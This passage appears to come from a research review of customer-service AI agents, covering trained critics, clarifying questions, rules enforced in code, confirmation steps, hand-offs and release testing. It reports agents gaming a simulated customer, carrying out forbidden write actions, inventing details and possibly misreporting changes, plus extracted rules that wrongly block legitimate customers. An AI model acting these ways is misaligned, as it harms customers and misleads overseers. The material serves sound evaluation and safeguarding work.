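The failure rate for customers who asked for something unavailable fell from 38.8% to 14.3%, and the agent served cooperative customers no worse than before. But the same simulator produced the training and test customers, who showed the same four behaviours and requested simple bookings. The experiment doesn't show how the agent would handle a behaviour it had not practised, such as a customer contradicting an earlier statement.

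An agent can also learn by trial and error. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to imitate example conversations, then had it practise with a simulated customer. The telecom tasks are the fairest test because the model did not practise on them. Imitation alone lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's telecom score from 24.8% to 19.3%, and practice then raised it to 28.3%. The gain on airline tasks was much larger, from 23.5% to 45.4%, but the model had practised on the original version of those tasks.

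Zhao and colleagues dropped τ-bench's requirement that the agent tell the customer certain facts, because it made it harder for the agent to learn to use the tools. An agent could therefore earn the full reward for refunding Mei Davis's water bottle without telling her the two amounts she asked about. They did not test the trained agent with difficult customers.

### A second model that checks each step

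In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, the critic, to review each message or tool call before the agent sends or runs it. The critic checks for invented details, broken rules and the wrong choice of tool. If it rejects a message or call, it gives a reason and the agent tries again. The researchers also trained the agent on successful conversations that the critic had guided.

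All the training used shop tasks, and some of the tests used τ-Trait's telecom and telehealth tasks. Each cell shows the success rate followed by pass^4, both in per cent.

| Agent | Airline | Telecom | Telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 32.5 / 24.0 | 25.0 / 11.1 | 22.5 / 10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained, with critic | 27.5 / 10.0 | 29.2 / 16.7 | 28.8 / 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 13.5 / 8.0 | 31.9 / 5.6 | 32.5 / 20.0 |
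| Qwen3-8B, trained, with critic | 20.5 / 12.0 | 38.9 / 27.8 | 32.5 / 25.0 |

The larger agent became much more consistent in telecom, but the smaller one got worse at airline tasks. There were only 18 telecom and 20 telehealth tasks, each run four times, so the larger agent's seven-point gain in telecom amounts to five more successful conversations. Saeidi and colleagues give one score per domain and don't compare steered with unsteered customers, so the agents may have improved at the tasks in general without becoming less sensitive to impatience or confusion.

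A poor critic can lower an agent's success rate. When GPT-4.1 was the critic for a Qwen3-32B agent, it objected to about two thirds of the agent's correct actions, and the average success rate fell from 31.7% to 22.8%. The trained critics objected to 15–18% of correct actions. With the better of the two, the success rate was about the same as without a critic, but pass^4 rose from 11.5% to 19.5%.

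### Restating the request

In a long conversation, an agent may forget part of the original request or a rule it read at the start. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, tested a remedy that requires no training. Whenever the customer writes, software gives the agent the new message along with the customer's earlier messages, a short list of relevant rules and a few suggested tools. Helper models choose the rules and tools.

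The remedy mainly made GPT-4o more consistent on τ-bench. It raised pass^5 by about 13 points, to 43%, but raised the average success rate only from 51.4% to 52.8%. It helped on airline tasks and slightly lowered the score on retail tasks.

The gain did not carry over reliably to another model. In later tests by Saeidi and colleagues, Qwen3-32B completed 35.0% of shop tasks with ordinary tool calling and 26.9% with restated requests. On τ-Trait's telehealth tasks, it scored 42% with ordinary tool calling and 45% with restated requests, and its pass^4 was 35% with both. Amir Saeidi is a lead author of both papers, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain these results.

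### Asking before acting

Restating a request can't supply a detail that the customer never gave. In earlier tests cited by *AgentAbstain* (2026), agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them, and ten models asked too few questions, especially late in a conversation.

Telling an agent to ask more questions is a crude solution. Mishra and colleagues also wrote instructions telling an agent to gather information through questions before calling a tool, but adding them to GPT-4o's ordinary tool calling lowered performance by 12%. *CLEAT* (2026) separately measures how often an agent asks when a request is vague and how often it correctly judges whether a question is needed. Methods that asked about equally often differed substantially in how often they judged this correctly.

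Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small separate model to decide when to ask. After each tool call, it reads the conversation and either asks the customer one question or stays silent. Its reward depends on how much the answer helps it predict what the customer wants:

reward = (log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)) / L,

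where P is the probability the model gives to the written description of the customer's goal, and L is the length of that description in tokens. If the answer raises the average probability per token from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward is log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18. Staying silent earns zero, and a distracting question can earn less than zero.

Five agents received vague versions of τ-bench requests. With the trained questioner, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with only 0.3 extra steps per conversation. An untrained model asked about twice as many questions and slightly lowered the score. The questioner had trained only on shop tasks, yet the gain was larger on airline tasks (5.4 points) than on shop tasks (1.4 points).

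Clarification can fix only failures caused by missing information. One weak agent in the study completed 15.4% of tasks when requests were vague, 17.8% with the questioner, and just 18% when it received the full request at the start. The questioner also asks only after a tool call has returned, which may be too late if the call changed data.

The reward would need to change for health services because it favours questions that reveal what the person wants. A triage agent must ask about signs of unlikely but dangerous conditions, such as whether a headache began suddenly.

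### Learning to please the simulator

An agent trained with simulated customers may learn only what works on the language model playing the customer. Deng and colleagues describe how an agent tended to earn the reward without learning to ask useful questions if the simulated customer revealed its goal even in reply to generic ones. They therefore trained the agent with a stricter simulated customer that gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

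Developers can choose rewards and tests that make pleasing the simulated customer useless. Zhao and colleagues rewarded their agent for producing the correct final database, not for winning the customer's approval. The agent trained with GPT-4o as the customer, and its performance also improved in an unfamiliar domain where GPT-4.1 played that role.

This reply is only partly convincing, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the same company and may both behave in ways that real people don't, such as volunteering an order number in a full sentence. A fairer test would have the same group of people use the agent before and after its training, which none of these training studies did.

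### Rules enforced in code

A rule in code applies in the same way whether the customer is calm or shouting. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules for the shop, airline and telecom company in τ²-bench. Their software intercepts every tool call and checks it against the current records and the conversation history. It blocks the call if no rule permits it, if any requirement is not met, or if information needed for the check is missing.

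Without this guard, five Qwen models carried out at least 33 forbidden write actions in 28 of 1,390 conversations, compared with none when the guard was on. The guard stopped 1,702 calls, including 338 write actions the customer had not confirmed.

Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the guard blocked calls without explanation. With an explanation of which rule had failed and how to satisfy it, success was 70.9%, and the difference from the original score could be due to chance. Even then, agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in only 9.1% of cases. Some of the other actions should never have been completed, but a customer's valid request could still go unfulfilled.

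Writing rules by hand takes skilled work, so *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to extract them from the written policy. The share of attempted write actions that broke the rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The 66.3% for the unguarded airline agent is partly due to a strict reading that requires a separate "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the figure is 36.8%.

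Extracted rules can also shut out legitimate customers. In Yu and colleagues' test, "authenticate the user" first became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the tools needed to identify them. In the telecom domain, an instruction to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Automatic checks of the rules' structure repaired or rejected 37% of the airline's draft rules and 13% of the shop's. These checks could not catch the faulty payment rule because its structure was sound. The researchers found the error by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

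The table compares what a rule and a customer's confirmation can do about different errors.

| Error | Rule in code | Customer's confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a ticket that the policy protects from cancellation | Blocks it | Little help, since the customer wants it |
| Exchanging an item before the customer agrees | Blocks it | Prevents it |
| Refunding the wrong item when both items qualify | Allows it | Catches it if the customer notices |
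| Promising a refund and never making it | Has no call to check | Gives the customer nothing to confirm |
| Giving wrong advice about a fare | Has no call to check | Gives the customer nothing to confirm |

Air Canada's chatbot made the last of these errors, so a guard on tool calls would not have helped Moffatt. Such a guard would also miss omitted write actions, which became more common when customers digressed. Bag charges are a more promising target, because code could calculate them instead of accepting the agent's number.

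### Confirming a misheard booking

In an invented example, a caller has booked her flights separately. The airline issues booking codes in sequence, so her Friday flight out has the code H4KTB and her Sunday flight home has H4KTD. She asks to cancel H4KTD, but the line is noisy and the agent hears H4KTB.

The lookup succeeds because that booking exists. The ownership rule allows the cancellation because the booking is hers, and both tickets are refundable. If the agent only repeats the code and asks for a "yes", she may hear the "B" as a "D" and agree.

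A better question describes the record: "Shall I cancel Friday's flight from Leeds to Dublin and refund £84 to your card?" The customer can then tell that the agent has the wrong flight. The agent asks her to repeat the code, giving a word for each letter, then finds Sunday's flight and reads out its details. It can cancel and refund the flight only after she says "yes" to those details.

The software must also match that "yes" to the right booking. In the system by Sankar and colleagues, a confirmation applies to one action with fixed details and can be used only once. If the agent switched back to Friday's flight or tried to cancel a second booking, it would need to ask again.

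Confirmation is weakest at the point where the system must decide whether the caller agreed. Sankar and colleagues' proofs don't cover the step from free conversation to a recorded "yes", and their experiment used a language model to simulate a confirmation screen. On the phone, a system could record even a murmur as a "yes". A text message with the flight details and a button would avoid this, but it would exclude callers who can't easily read or use a smartphone. Confirmation also adds a step for impatient customers, so a service should require it only for write actions, not for lookups. One of the faulty rules that Yu and colleagues caught would have required approval to check a flight's status.

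### Handing over to a person

Some decisions need an employee's approval. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that pauses before sensitive tool calls, such as changes to a database, until someone approves them. This is less disruptive than a full hand-off because the agent can continue the conversation afterwards. But a hurried employee may approve requests without reading them, and customers have to wait if nobody is available.

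If handing a case to an employee costs $6 in staff time and a wrong write action costs $60 to fix, handing off saves money on average when the chance of an error exceeds 10%. With a possible heart attack, an error could do so much harm that even a small doubt justifies handing off. The chance of an error is hard to estimate, though, because the confidence agents state is often a poor guide to whether they are right.

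Observable events are safer triggers: a request for a person, two failed identity checks, or a rule that blocks the same action twice. Repeated blocking is a useful sign because agents often retry blocked actions. In the test by Sankar and colleagues, one small model tried each forbidden action about 1.9 times when it received no explanation. A tool call with an unknown result also needs attention, since repeating it could issue a second refund.

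Agents that transfer customers too readily, as GPT-4.1-mini did with impatient ones, fill the queue for human staff. But if an agent waits too long, the employee may be unable to fix the problem. In the τ-bench shop, for example, if the agent has already exchanged one of two items, an employee bound by the same policy can't add the second. A doubtful case should therefore reach a person before the agent changes any records.

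Training can also discourage necessary hand-offs. Zhao and colleagues' agents transferred fewer conversations as training went on, which the researchers interpret as greater efficiency. But a hand-off was the correct outcome in only eight of τ-bench's 165 tasks, so in the other 157 an agent received no credit for recognizing its confusion and handing off. Mishra and colleagues' question-asking agent hands off when a customer's statements seem unreliable. This protects the records, but it could also transfer someone who has only misremembered a booking number.

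None of these experiments measured what the employee receives at the hand-off. At a minimum, the employee needs the customer's request in the customer's own words, the details the agent has verified, every write action the agent has completed or attempted, and the reason for the hand-off. The list of actions should come from the software's log rather than the agent's summary, because the agent may report a change it never made.

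### Testing before and after release

Shim and colleagues' results show why a release test needs a minimum score for each type of customer. The agent trained on equal shares of difficult behaviours has the best average, 86.9%, so a company that looked only at averages would release it. But it scores 78.4% with incomplete messages and would fail a test that required at least 80% for every type. The agent with extra training on those messages would pass, with an average of 86.6% and a lowest score of 82.3%.

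The company should use several language models to play the customer, because an agent's score can depend heavily on which model is used. It should examine the lowest score as well as the mean. A low score may come from a weakness in the agent or from a simulated customer that fails to give its details, and the company can tell which only by reading the conversations.

A smaller test with people can then check the simulated results. Fifty conversations give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, which is precise enough to expose a badly misleading simulation but not to compare groups. A company would need roughly 300 conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 11 points, like the one between speakers of the two American dialects. It could recruit most participants from the groups it has the strongest reason to expect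 are served poorly, such as callers with strong accents.

A company can test new rules on recorded conversations before letting the rules block any actions, as Yu and colleagues did. They flagged any rule that would have refused at least 90% of an action's uses in successful conversations. A rule that wrongly refused half of those uses would not be flagged, so staff should also read a sample of the refusals.

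After release, staff can use the same rules to search the logs for forbidden actions. Even if they find none in 300 conversations, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100 cases among 10,000 customers. Staff also need to read randomly chosen conversations, including ones that ended politely. Counting abandoned conversations, repeat contacts and hand-offs for each channel and language would help them find customers whom the agent is failing without breaking any rule.
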